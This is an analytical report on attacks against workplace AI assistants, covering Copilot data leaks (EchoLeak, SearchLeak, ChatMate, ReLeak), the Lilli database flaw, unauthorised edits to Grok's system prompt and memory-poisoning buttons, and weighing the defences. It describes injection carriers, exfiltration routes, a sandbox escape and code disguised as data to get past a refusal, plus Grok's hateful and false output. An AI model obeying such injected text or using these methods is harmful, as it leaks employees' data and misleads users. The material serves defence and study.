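| Copilot, 2024 | An email or shared document | Use Copilot on it, then click a link |
| Slack AI, 2024 | An account in the workspace | Ask about the secret, then click a link |
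| EchoLeak, 2025 | An email | Ask about a topic the email covered |

Ravia's claim is narrower than Reddy and Gujral's and holds up better. Ravia writes that earlier attacks either required the user to point the chatbot at the malicious material or severely restricted what the attacker could take. EchoLeak was probably the first published attack on a major workplace assistant in which an outsider delivered the malicious material, the victim asked an unrelated question and data leaked without a click. None of the four earlier demonstrations combined all three. Other attacks had already extracted data from real products, and Willison reasonably called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks seen in a dozen of them.

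### What the proposed fixes would cost

Reddy and Gujral propose several defences and include a table of which ones should stop each step. They ran no experiments, so the table is a set of informed guesses.

One proposal is to wrap outside text in markers and tell the model never to follow commands inside them. The paper concedes that Copilot might then ignore relevant information. For example, if a customer emails to ask for a later delivery date, the employee may well want Copilot to act on the request.

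A firmer version would have Copilot answer from internal sources by default and include outside ones only when the employee asked. Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak would then fail "by design", yet their table lists this defence as failing to stop a zero-click leak. Both can be right, because the default would keep the malicious email out of an answer about leave, but the danger would return once the employee asked Copilot to include outside mail. The default would also make Copilot worse at everyday work. Someone who asked for the latest on a building project would get their colleagues' messages but miss the contractor's email about a delay.

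Restricting what leaves the system is less disruptive. Microsoft could remove every link and image that points outside an approved list, shorten that list, and stop its own services from fetching arbitrary addresses. Employees would lose some useful links and previews. These restrictions would have stopped EchoLeak from sending data to the attacker, but the email could still have made Copilot give a false answer. The restrictions also have to cover every route out of the system. In December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reported three new zero-click leaks in Copilot.

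Reddy and Gujral also suggest scanning answers for passwords and personal data, and flagging unusually long replies or random-looking text. An HR chatbot routinely handles personal data, so a strict scanner would often block the salary or leave balance that an employee had legitimately asked for.

Human approval has the highest rating in their table. Copilot would need the employee's permission before contacting an outside address. This would preserve most of its functions but interrupt employees, and people who see permission requests many times a day tend to approve them without reading. The request would also have to show what data was about to leave, because an employee who saw only the name of a Microsoft service would have had little reason to refuse.

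## Later attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot and how far defences work

In 2026, three security companies published new ways to steal a firm's data through Copilot. Varonis disclosed SearchLeak in June, Rubrik published the details of ChatMate in August, and Cato AI Labs disclosed ReLeak in December. Cato's researchers also found EchoLeak while at Aim Security, which Cato Networks has since bought. All three companies demonstrated their attacks, but none reported one against a real firm. Microsoft has since fixed the flaws.

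### SearchLeak: a link that asks the question

Copilot has a search page for a company's mail, calendars and files. The page accepts a query in its web address, so a link can open it with a search already filled in. *SearchLeak* (2026) describes how Varonis researchers put instructions in the link instead of search words. When an employee clicked it, Copilot carried out the instructions at once. The employee was already signed in, so the attacker needed no password. Ordinary anti-phishing tools let the link through because it led to Microsoft's own site.

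EchoLeak's instructions were in an email that Copilot retrieved, while SearchLeak's were in the field meant for the employee's own request. Training a model to follow its user and ignore commands in retrieved documents would not have protected it against SearchLeak, because the attacker's text looked like the user's.

The attack sent the stolen data out in an image address, as EchoLeak had. Microsoft's safeguard turned any web code in an answer into harmless text, but only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image. The browser accepted images from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which has a feature that fetches a picture from any address a visitor supplies, so Bing's server fetched the attacker's address with the stolen data in it. Varonis notes that the attack needed all three weaknesses, so Microsoft could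 have stopped it by fixing any one of them.

In the demonstration, Copilot sent out an email title containing a security code. Such codes can let an attacker into the employee's other accounts. Varonis adds that Copilot could search everything the employee had access to, including meeting notes, salary information and acquisition plans. Microsoft rated the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, critical. It patched its own servers in early June, before the disclosure on 15 June, and customers had nothing to install, according to Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824*. Varonis does not say whether anyone had exploited the flaw before then.

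### ChatMate: an attacker who can reply

Copilot can write and run small programs, for example to add up spreadsheet columns. It runs them in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes how Rubrik's researchers got out of it.

The attack started with a Word document that looked like a routine business letter but contained instructions, hidden behind a white rectangle, for Copilot to run a program. Copilot received these instructions when an employee uploaded the document and asked it to fill in the details. Copilot normally refused to run code that inspected the sandbox, but Lahav got around this by compressing the code and presenting it as data for a speed test. In rare cases, Copilot unpacked the data without running it, examined the contents and refused.

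The next steps mostly used conventional hacking techniques. Ordinary programs in the sandbox could edit its startup script, which allowed the researchers to gain administrator rights there. They then used a flaw in Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to take control of the sandbox's host computer. Microsoft had cut the sandbox off from the internet, but the host was still connected.

At first the researchers could steal only files that passed through the sandbox, and for about a week Lahav thought this was the limit. But an attacker could also use the connection to send prompts to Copilot, because the hidden instructions told it to treat the program's output as further instructions. The attacker could read each full answer before deciding what to ask next. Copilot answered using the employee's access to mail, files, calendar and chats. In EchoLeak the attacker had to decide in advance what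 to ask for, whereas in this attack they could list the employee's recent emails and then request the most interesting ones.

Lahav calls this "remote prompt execution" and describes ChatMate as the first publicly documented case, but concedes that Reprompt, an earlier Varonis attack on Copilot, worked in a closely related way. Reprompt's server could choose its next instruction based on Copilot's last response, whereas ChatMate gave a person general control of the conversation.

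The researchers could not reach other firms' sandboxes because Azure's isolation between customers held. Microsoft fixed the flaws before Lahav recorded the full demonstration, so the recording simulates the connection to the attacker. *Phantom Keystrokes* (Fiehler, 2026), Rubrik's summary for business readers, calls the attack "relatively easy to do". But Lahav's account of dead ends, and of giving up for about a month, suggests that the attack was hard to build, though sending the finished document to another victim would have been easy.

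Lahav reported the flaws on 10 February. Microsoft paid a $48,000 reward for the sandbox escape and listed it as CVE-2026-32193, with a severity of 8.8 out of 10. The underlying Azure flaw also affected products other than Copilot, so it was relevant to some firms without a staff chatbot.

### ReLeak: three more ways out

Like EchoLeak, ReLeak began with an email that the employee did not have to open. Faisal (2026) reports in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that Copilot retrieved the email while answering an ordinary work question, and that Microsoft's defences against injected instructions blocked none of the three attacks. The attacks differed in how they sent the data out.

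The first sent the data through Bing, again in an image address. Antipov (2026) points out in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that SearchLeak had used a similar channel but needed a click. Microsoft had patched SearchLeak in early June, but Simonovich and colleagues at Cato could still get data out through Bing when they tested Copilot that summer, so the patch had evidently left another path to Bing open.

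The second attack used Copilot's ability to create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. The email made Copilot save a file containing a link whose address contained confidential data. When Microsoft's servers processed the new file in the background, they contacted that address. Antipov reports that in tests the data leaked between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the file. An investigator who checked only the network traffic during the conversation would have missed the leak.

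In the third attack, Cato's researchers sent data directly out of the sandbox, even though Microsoft's documentation guarantees that such sandboxes have no network traffic in either direction. It was the second time in 2026 that researchers had defeated this isolation, after ChatMate. The flaw's severity score rose from 7.4 to 8.6 on review. Agents that customers build in Copilot Studio can use the same code tool, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

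Cato reported the three attacks between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft took four to seven weeks to fix the sandbox and about three months or more to close the Bing route. When Cato published its findings on 3 December, it knew of no affected customers or real-world attacks.

### The lethal trifecta

| Attack | How the attacker's text got in | What the employee did | How the data got out | Fixed in 2026 |
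|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchLeak | Link with a search filled in | Clicked the link | Image request through Bing | Early June |
| ChatMate | Hidden text in a Word document | Uploaded the document | Computer hosting the sandbox | 19 March and mid-April |
| ReLeak, images | Email | Asked a work question | Image request through Bing | 15 November |
| ReLeak, files | Email | Asked a work question | Background processing of a new file | 11 November |
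| ReLeak, code | Email | Asked a work question | Direct connection from the sandbox | 17 September |

Each attack combined text from an outsider, access to the employee's private data and some way of sending that data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and pointed it out in EchoLeak in 2025. The theft fails if any one of the three is missing, because the attacker then cannot direct the model, has nothing to steal or cannot get the data out of the firm.

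A firm could apply this rule to a chatbot that answers questions about leave by removing any one element. It could let the chatbot read only policies that HR has checked, and switch off email, uploads and links that pre-fill a question. It could withhold personnel files and staff conversations, and offer the chatbot as a public guide to published policies. Or it could keep emails and files but block all outside images, links and connections. The rule addresses only data theft, so a malicious email could still cause a false answer, or make the chatbot delete files if it had that power.

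Firms want Copilot to read both mail and files, so in practice the defence is often to block the routes by which data can leave. Blocking every route is hard. EchoLeak used Teams, and the 2026 attacks used Bing, file processing and the sandbox. Faisal observes that each new ability Microsoft gave Copilot, such as displaying images or running code, also became a new way for data to leave. Blocking most routes is worthwhile, but an attacker who knows one that remains open still has all three elements.

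The firm might do better by separating the elements in time. For example, once Copilot had read an email from outside, it could disable outside images and code until the employee started a new conversation. Memory would complicate this, because an instruction stored there would carry over into the new conversation. CoSnitch, another Copilot attack that Varonis found, let attackers plant such instructions, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*.

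### Can developers fix prompt injection?

David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as fully as they can prevent SQL injection. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy vulnerability, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises firms to plan for some attacks to succeed. If a firm cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable.

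The centre's concern comes partly from the history of SQL injection. Attackers were using it in the 1990s, but it peaked only around 2010, when websites everywhere depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. It took a decade of breaches for safer methods to become normal. David C fears a similar wave of breaches if firms build language models into most of their software before they think about prompt injection.

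Developers who work on the model itself reasonably argue that a defence can be useful without being perfect, just as a spam filter is useful even though it lets some messages through. Training and classifiers can stop crude attacks, and Microsoft found that marking outside material as data makes injection harder.

The comparison with spam filtering makes the defences look somewhat better than they are, since a missed spam message wastes a few seconds, while a leaked salary file cannot be made secret again. The failures in Copilot also show that skilled researchers can get past this kind of protection. They do not show how often the protection works, because researchers publish the attacks that succeed and would probably not publish those that fail.

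A more promising approach puts the protection in the software around the model. David C prefers such safeguards and cites a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major works on them. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to find a contractor's latest email and enter the new delivery date in the calendar. One model sees only this request and writes a plan. A second model reads the email but has no access to other files and may return only a date. Ordinary software then carries out the plan. If the email also contains an order to send out the salary files, the software does not send them, because the plan has no such step and the second model cannot add one.

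This is close to a parameterised query, with a slot that accepts only a date, though the contractor can still supply a false one. The design also requires the task to be set before anyone opens the email, so it cannot help much when an employee asks the assistant to do whatever the email requests. It would not have stopped SearchLeak either, because the first model would have treated the attacker's text as the employee's request and planned from it.

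Despite the argument over "fixing" injection, David C and the designers of such systems both assume that the model will sometimes follow the wrong instruction, and rely on ordinary software to limit the damage. For a leave chatbot with a handful of tasks, that software can give a firm guarantee against many attacks. A general assistant has too many possible tasks for the same guarantee, and the centre's pessimism seems justified for Copilot on the record so far.

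### Low rates and repeated attempts

Developers often measure a defence by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model follows the injected instruction. Even if this rate is low, an attacker can raise the chance of success by trying repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

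Take an imaginary defence that stops 99% of attempts, so that p is 0.01. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once. A defence ten times as good only means that the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts:

| Attempts | If 1% succeed | If 0.1% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
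| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |

An attempt here is one instance of the model reading the attacker's text. Sending 100 emails produces fewer than 100 attempts if Copilot never retrieves some of them. But a single email sent to every employee of a large firm can produce many attempts, and the attacker may need only one of those attempts to leak data.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of the results of the others. Copies of the same email break this assumption. Suppose that one wording in 100 always works and the other 99 never do. An attacker who picks a wording at random and sends it 100 times has a 1% chance of at least one success, rather than the 63% the formula gives.

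The assumption also fails in the other direction when an attacker learns from failure, because later attempts become more likely to succeed. According to Antipov, Cato's researchers directed AI agents that wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempts. Using agents this way improves the attempts and reduces the effort each one takes. A success rate therefore means little unless the developer also states how many attempts the testers made and whether they could adapt.

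Monitoring can limit the number of attempts. David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and use of other software, since attackers usually have to refine an attack and failed attempts may expose them. But they can do much of that refining on other systems. Lahav developed ChatMate on Rubrik's own Copilot and then rented an identical sandbox from Azure. A firm that received the finished document would have had no earlier failures in its logs.

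### Attacks in the wild

Researchers have found injected instructions on public websites, although most were amateurish. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that adds between two and three billion web pages a month. SecurityWeek reports that Google's researchers looked for known injection patterns, then used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false alarms. These were very common because research papers and security articles quote injections to explain them. A workplace classifier would face the same difficulty with an IT department's email warning staff about prompt injection.

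Google mostly found website authors who seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks. Some pages contained instructions for AI assistants to delete all the files on their users' computers, but Google thought such simple injections were unlikely to work. It did not find people using the advanced methods from recent research at scale. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to the passages quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, but that percentage alone doesn't show how many pages were involved.

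Forcepoint, a security company, also published evidence of injections on websites that week. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers both reports and concludes that the open web is "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents. Google's findings support "slowly" better than "filling up". Training and classifiers should also handle crude attacks best, so the results are some comfort to a firm whose chatbot reads the web.

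Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that both the owners of a website and its contributors can plant instructions for chatbots. A chatbot that looked up a benefits provider could pick up instructions from a stranger's comment on the provider's forum along with the official text.

The web searches are weaker evidence about the attacks that worked on Copilot. Google searched for patterns it already knew, and EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifiers by avoiding such patterns. Google's search also counted planted instructions whether or not any AI system had followed them. A public archive of web pages contains no company mailboxes, where EchoLeak and ReLeak began, so evidence of an attack there would have to come from the vendor or the firm's own logs.

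## Lilli and Grok: who can rewrite a chatbot's instructions

The attacks on Copilot gave the model an outsider's text and relied on the model to follow it. An attacker who can edit the system prompt does not need to trick the model, because the model is supposed to follow that text. In March 2026 a security start-up, CodeWall, reported that it had gained the ability to edit the system prompt of Lilli, the internal chatbot of the consulting firm McKinsey. There is no report that anyone used this ability. In May 2025, however, someone did change the system prompt of Grok, the public chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, without authorisation.

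### How an AI agent reached Lilli's database

McKinsey launched Lilli in 2023 to answer consultants' questions using more than 100,000 internal documents. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, more than 70% of the firm's over 43,000 employees use Lilli, and they send it over 500,000 prompts a month.

CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that an AI model had chosen McKinsey as the target. He had asked it for high-profile organisations that publish rules for outsiders who report security flaws. CodeWall then gave an AI agent only a domain name and set it to work on McKinsey. An AI agent is a model that plans and carries out a series of steps with software tools.

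The agent found that McKinsey had left the documentation for Lilli's API on the public internet. An API is the set of addresses, called endpoints, at which a system accepts requests from other programs. The documentation described more than 200 endpoints, 22 of which did not require a login. One of those 22 saved users' searches to Lilli's main database.

A search request to such an endpoint contains a field name and a value, for example "query" and "parental leave". Lilli's programmers protected the values with parameterised queries, the standard remedy for SQL injection, but their code pasted the field names straight into the SQL command. People using the normal search page never see those names, but a program that writes its own requests can put anything there, including SQL. D'Angelo points out in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that parameterised queries do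 not protect column and table names the way they protect values.

The agent noticed the flaw because the database's error messages repeated the field names. It then made fifteen attempts, learning a little more about the structure of the query from each error, until it received real data. Price said this took two hours and $20 in model fees, and that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years.

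The agent also found that Lilli returned some records without checking whether the person asking had a right to them. The agent could combine the two flaws to read individual employees' search histories. CodeWall wrote to McKinsey on 1 March, and McKinsey closed the open endpoints the next day.

### How much was exposed

CodeWall published these figures on 9 March for the data it could reach:

| Data | Number reported |
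|---|---|
| Chat messages, stored as plain text | 46.5 million |
| Passages from the knowledge base | 3.68 million |
| Files | 728,000 |
| AI assistants | 384,000 |
| User accounts | 57,000 |
| Prompt and model configurations | 95 |

CodeWall sells automated security testing, and its post ends with an appeal for customers. Price told the Financial Times, in *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*, that the company had no other employees. Kiledjian, in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, finds the flaw credible but objects that CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof of the scale. The post also doesn't clearly distinguish between data the agent could have reached, data it opened and data it copied. Some of the totals may just be counts of database rows.

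The number of messages is believable. At 500,000 prompts a month for two and a half years, each with an answer, Lilli would have handled about 30 million messages, and heavier use could account for the rest of the claimed total. The number of files is more doubtful. A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that CodeWall had reached a list of file names, and that the files were stored elsewhere and "never at risk". In its post, CodeWall mentions download addresses as well as names, but does not say that the agent opened any files.

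McKinsey confirmed the flaw. Its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) reports that an investigation, supported by an outside forensics company, found no evidence that this researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data. This can be true even if CodeWall's figures are right, since an agent can count millions of messages and read only a few. But the statement covers only client data. In it, McKinsey does not deny that the agent read employees' search histories or Lilli's system prompts.

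Price also told The Stack that McKinsey's staff had proofread and edited the post before it appeared. If so, McKinsey had a chance to object to the figures, though it may have corrected only what it cared about most. Price thinks McKinsey's published rules permitted the test. Kiledjian doubts this because nobody has confirmed that those rules covered Lilli's live database.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* classifies the case as an incident, not just a vulnerability, because CodeWall reported that it had accessed a live system. This classification seems right, although there is no known harm to a client or employee.

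### Why the prompts matter more than the files

Lilli's system prompts were in the same database, and CodeWall says the flaw let it write to that database as well as read from it. One command could therefore have changed the instructions behind every answer. According to Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), this is at least as serious as the exposure of the messages and files.

Editing the prompts would have influenced the advice Lilli gave from then on, while a thief would have obtained only what consultants had already written. A changed system prompt would have reached everyone who used Lilli, about 30,000 people if 70% of the staff did. EchoLeak worked only if the victim asked a question that brought up the attacker's email. Developers also train models to give priority to the operator's text, so the model would have obeyed the forged instruction more reliably than one hidden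 in an email.

An attacker might have needed to add only one sentence to make Lilli play down legal risks when consultants asked about an acquisition. A similar sentence in an HR chatbot's instructions might make it tell everyone who asks about parental leave that they need their manager's consent. CodeWall adds that an attacker could have made Lilli include confidential details in its answers, which consultants might then have pasted into documents for clients.

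The theft would still have been worse for some people, because McKinsey could restore a prompt but could not make an employee's leaked messages private again. For McKinsey, which sells advice, a changed prompt would have been worse, because the firm might have had to recheck months of work without knowing which answers the change had affected.

CodeWall says it limited its testing to confirming the flaws. It does not claim to have altered a prompt, and it has not published proof that it could. The number of prompts is also uncertain. Wharton refers to 95 writable system prompts, but CodeWall lists 95 "configs" for 12 types of model, and a configuration may include settings other than a prompt.

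Several critics object to calling this an attack on AI. D'Angelo, a co-founder of the AI-testing company Promptfoo, describes it as a conventional software failure that happened to reach an AI system. Nobody had to manipulate the model. Kiledjian agrees, and CodeWall itself calls SQL injection one of the oldest kinds of bug. The critics are right about how the agent got in, and because the flaw was conventional, McKinsey could fix it within a day. The critics also accept that the chatbot made the consequences worse, because an attacker with access to Lilli's database could have changed how the system interpreted accurate records, as well as falsifying records as in an ordinary application.

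### Would a changed prompt leave a trace?

CodeWall claims that a modified prompt, unlike a hacked server, "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian calls this too absolute, because whether there is a trail depends on the operator logging changes to the database, keeping old versions of its prompts and running software that flags unusual activity.

An attack like CodeWall's would probably have left some ordinary traces too. The agent sent its commands as web requests, which servers normally log, and its failed attempts produced a series of database errors. But many web logs record only the address contacted, without the content of the request. They might have shown that a stranger used the search endpoint, but not that they had rewritten a prompt.

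CodeWall's claim therefore holds only for an operator that keeps poor records, and McKinsey has not said publicly what records it kept. McKinsey's *Five lessons from Lilli's development* recommends measuring the effect of each new prompt version. This suggests that the developers tracked versions, but they may not have logged changes to the live database.

If Lilli had no such log, even a careful forensic investigation could not rule out an earlier edit. McKinsey could compare the current prompts with copies it knew to be good. That would expose a change still in place, but not one that an attacker made in January and reversed in February.

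### Grok's system prompt in May 2025

Grok answers questions in public posts on X, Musk's social network. In mid-May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, animals and taxes. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes a user who asked whether a report of a pitcher's pay was accurate. Grok's answer was about attacks on white farmers and did not mention baseball. Experts told Czopek that it was inaccurate to call the situation in South Africa a genocide.

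xAI announced that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*, xAI did not disclose who was responsible. It did say that the person had got around its review process for prompt changes, and it promised measures to stop employees from doing so again, which implies that the culprit worked there.

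It was the second such edit in three months. In February, users who asked Grok to name the biggest spreader of misinformation on X found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading it. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, wrote that an employee had made the change thinking it would help, and that the company reversed it once users pointed it out.

Users found both edits quickly, because in February they could ask Grok what its instructions were, and in May its replies were obviously off topic. A subtler edit could have lasted much longer. If the May instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, most users would never have seen its effect, and those who did might have taken it for Grok's usual answer.

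IT-Online reports that xAI afterwards said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change, add checks to stop employees from editing a prompt without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On 8 July, less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames. The posts were public, so they caused actual harm rather than just demonstrating a risk. xAI disabled the bot that evening.

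This time xAI blamed a code update rather than an unauthorised edit. In the statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces, the company says that an update to other code that fed into Grok brought obsolete instructions back into use for 16 hours. xAI says its staff tested parts of the instructions and identified three passages as the cause. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and the others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. According to xAI, the three together led Grok to prioritise engaging the user over its other values and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread. Tay had also repeated its users' abuse, but in Grok's case the operator's instructions encouraged it.

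Other accounts attribute the posts to a different instruction, which xAI had added to its published prompt the weekend before: not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Czopek's article links the posts to that change and to Grok's training, which drew partly on posts from X. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that one sentence can fundamentally change how such a system responds. The explanations could both be right, since Grok may have received the old and new instructions at once. Only xAI is known to have tested the passages separately, and it had an interest in blaming leftover code rather than a sentence it had just chosen to add.

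The July failure also exposed a gap in the remedy from May. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison noticed that the line about offending people did not appear in the history of prompts xAI had published. The company updated its public copy by hand. Someone who checked GitHub on 8 July would have read a prompt that lacked one of the instructions xAI later blamed.

### How the US government responded

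The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, met with xAI in June 2025. In August it launched USAi, a platform where federal staff can try different models, without Grok. It had also made no deal with xAI like the ones it had with OpenAI and Anthropic. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* cites a Wired report, based on two sources, that a planned deal had fallen through because of the antisemitic posts. GSA said only that the absence of a model was not a final decision.

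GSA hesitated only briefly. On 25 September it agreed to let agencies buy Grok for 42 cents until March 2027. FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* reports that, according to an official, GSA's safety team had tried to reproduce the problems in Grok 3 and Grok 4 and had tested for systematic bias. Based on the results, GSA decided that agencies could use Grok 4 within its guidelines. Politics may also have played a part. SlashGear's *US Government Signs Deal To Use Elon Musk's Grok AI* cites Wired's finding that GSA was urged in internal White House emails in late August to approve Grok "ASAP".

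Officials disagreed about Grok into 2026. In February, The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026) described a GSA report that found a "broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". People who had reviewed Grok for the government said that it was more susceptible to data poisoning than other models. The National Security Agency had raised particular security concerns in a classified review in November 2024. GSA's purchasing chief replied that the agency had followed its procedures and stood by its decision. Much of this comes from unnamed officials, and a test of a model without safeguards does not show how it behaves with them. The test does suggest that the safety of a government version of Grok depends heavily on its system prompt and filters, and therefore on who can change them.

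The Pentagon went ahead anyway. It had agreed in December 2025 to add Grok to GenAI.mil, its chatbot platform for staff, and Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported a further deal in February. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) objected in a letter to the defense secretary, citing the concerns of both GSA and the National Security Agency.

Grok went live on GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026, supplied under the name Starshield AI. The Department of War, the administration's name for the Pentagon, said that 1.7 million people had used the platform since its launch, but Grok was not available there until that day. Vincent (2026) explains in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that Grok had cleared Impact Level 5, an authorisation for systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data. That clearance is relevant to the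 kind of exposure found at McKinsey, but it does not test whether Grok's answers are biased.

On 29 September the White House launched America.gov, a public chatbot for government services that runs on Google's Gemini and Grok. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) relays the Associated Press's account of the first day. When asked about the 2020 election, the chatbot first said that official sources showed no widespread fraud that had changed the outcome. It began to refuse "political questions" while Trump was still speaking at the launch. The operator is entitled to make such a change, but outsiders cannot tell whether staff edited a system prompt, added a filter or did something else.

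### Controls on prompt changes

A version history records each change to a prompt, with its date, its author and the previous text. Programmers already keep such histories for code, and git is the standard tool. *Claude system prompts as a git timeline* (Willison, 2026) uses git to arrange the prompts that Anthropic publishes for its chatbot Claude, so readers can see which words changed between versions. With such a history, an operator can restore the last good text in minutes. But the history must be stored where an attacker cannot reach it. In Lilli's database, someone with write access might have been able to alter both the prompt and its history.

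Review means that a second person approves a change before it takes effect. xAI had such a process in May 2025, and someone got around it. Review protects a prompt only if the live system blocks every unapproved change, even one from a senior engineer. A small HR team may find this tedious when correcting a date in its leave chatbot's instructions. The team could use a faster process for emergency changes, as long as another person checked them afterwards.

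Storing the prompts separately would have helped McKinsey most. If the web application has permission to read the prompts but not to change them, an SQL injection through that application cannot change them either. D'Angelo would also protect the rules that decide which documents a chatbot retrieves and who may see them in this way, since changing those rules can distort an answer just as effectively. Separate storage does little against an insider who is authorised to edit the prompts.

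An integrity check can catch a change that gets past the other controls. When reviewers approve a prompt, software computes its hash, a short string of characters that will almost certainly differ if anyone alters even one letter. The chatbot computes the hash again before using the prompt and stops if it doesn't match the approved one. The approved hash also needs protection, because an attacker who could replace both the prompt and the hash would pass the check.

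The check should also cover all the standing instructions that the model receives, after the software has put them together. In July 2025, by xAI's account, the obsolete instructions entered through other code, so a hash of the main prompt file might still have matched. The operator should publish or archive the combined text automatically, which would have avoided the gap that Willison found in xAI's public record.

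None of this helps if reviewers approve a bad instruction, so operators also need to test the answers. Before each change, and at intervals afterwards, they can ask the chatbot a fixed set of questions and compare its replies with the correct ones. For example, a chatbot that answers questions about leave should give a mother and a father with the same entitlement the same figure before and after someone edits its prompt. These tests catch only the errors that someone thought to look for, so an attacker who knew the questions could write an instruction that changed only the answers to other questions.

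Wharton advises firms to ask after any intrusion whether someone altered the model's behaviour and whether its earlier answers need rechecking. Firms can recheck answers efficiently only if the system stored the prompt version with each one. For example, an employer that found a false leave rule in its chatbot's instructions could then contact only the people who had received the wrong answer, instead of warning the whole staff.

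## Web buttons that plant lasting preferences in an assistant's memory

A button on a web page may be all an attacker needs to plant a false memory in a user's assistant. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that ordinary companies were already trying this as marketing. A false memory affects only that user's assistant, whereas editing a system prompt can change the answers everyone gets but requires access to the operator's systems.

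### Attempts by 31 companies

In a 60-day period, Microsoft's security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found at least 50 distinct prompts telling an assistant to remember a company as a trusted source or recommend it first. The prompts came from 31 real companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. One of the companies sold security products.

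The companies had put these prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and share links. A typical prompt asked the assistant to summarise an article and to remember the website as an authority on its subject. The most aggressive prompts put a whole advertisement into the assistant's memory, including a list of product features. Microsoft calls the practice AI recommendation poisoning. It is a form of memory poisoning, which is data poisoning aimed at an assistant's memory.

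Microsoft traced the trend to free tools such as CiteMET, which supplies ready-made code for the buttons. Other firms charge for the service. Seatext's *Conversational Search Optimization* advertises "AI memory injection" that records a customer's brand as the best in its market.

Search Engine Land describes such buttons as shortcuts that let readers summarise a page or save it in their assistant's memory. That description is fair if the button mentions the memory, but Search Engine Journal objected that nothing in the link warned readers about it. *AI Recommendation Poisoning*, by the security company Reflectiz, reports hidden memory instructions on the blog of a firm that sells software for managing users' consent. A web security firm had put "ask AI" buttons on pages comparing it with its competitors. When readers clicked for a second opinion, the button instructed their assistant to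 rely solely on the firm's own page and to save the firm as a trusted source.

### From a click to a stored preference

Like SearchLeak, the buttons use a link that opens an assistant in the reader's own account with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains the request for a summary and the instruction about memory. Some assistants run the prompt immediately, while others wait for the reader to press Enter.

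The user gets the summary they wanted. If the attack works, the model also saves a short note, perhaps that the user considers this company the best source on cloud computing. The note may not mention the button or the web page, so it looks like a preference the user expressed.

When the user starts a new conversation, the software adds all saved memories, or those that seem relevant, to the context. The planted note can then influence an answer unrelated to the original article.

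If an assistant has no memory, an injected instruction normally stops working when the conversation ends, because it is not carried into the next one. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that tells an assistant to forward invoices to an attacker. An assistant without memory might leak a single invoice, but an assistant that stores the instruction as a preference could leak every later invoice too. A poisoned company document can also do lasting damage, but it affects anyone whose question retrieves it, while a planted memory affects one user across conversations.

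### The executive's supplier comparison

Microsoft illustrates the danger with a hypothetical chief financial officer who clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post. The button plants a memory that Relecloud, a fictitious company, is the best cloud provider to recommend for business investments. Weeks later, the officer asks the assistant to compare cloud providers. The assistant produces a detailed analysis that strongly recommends Relecloud, and the firm signs a contract worth millions.

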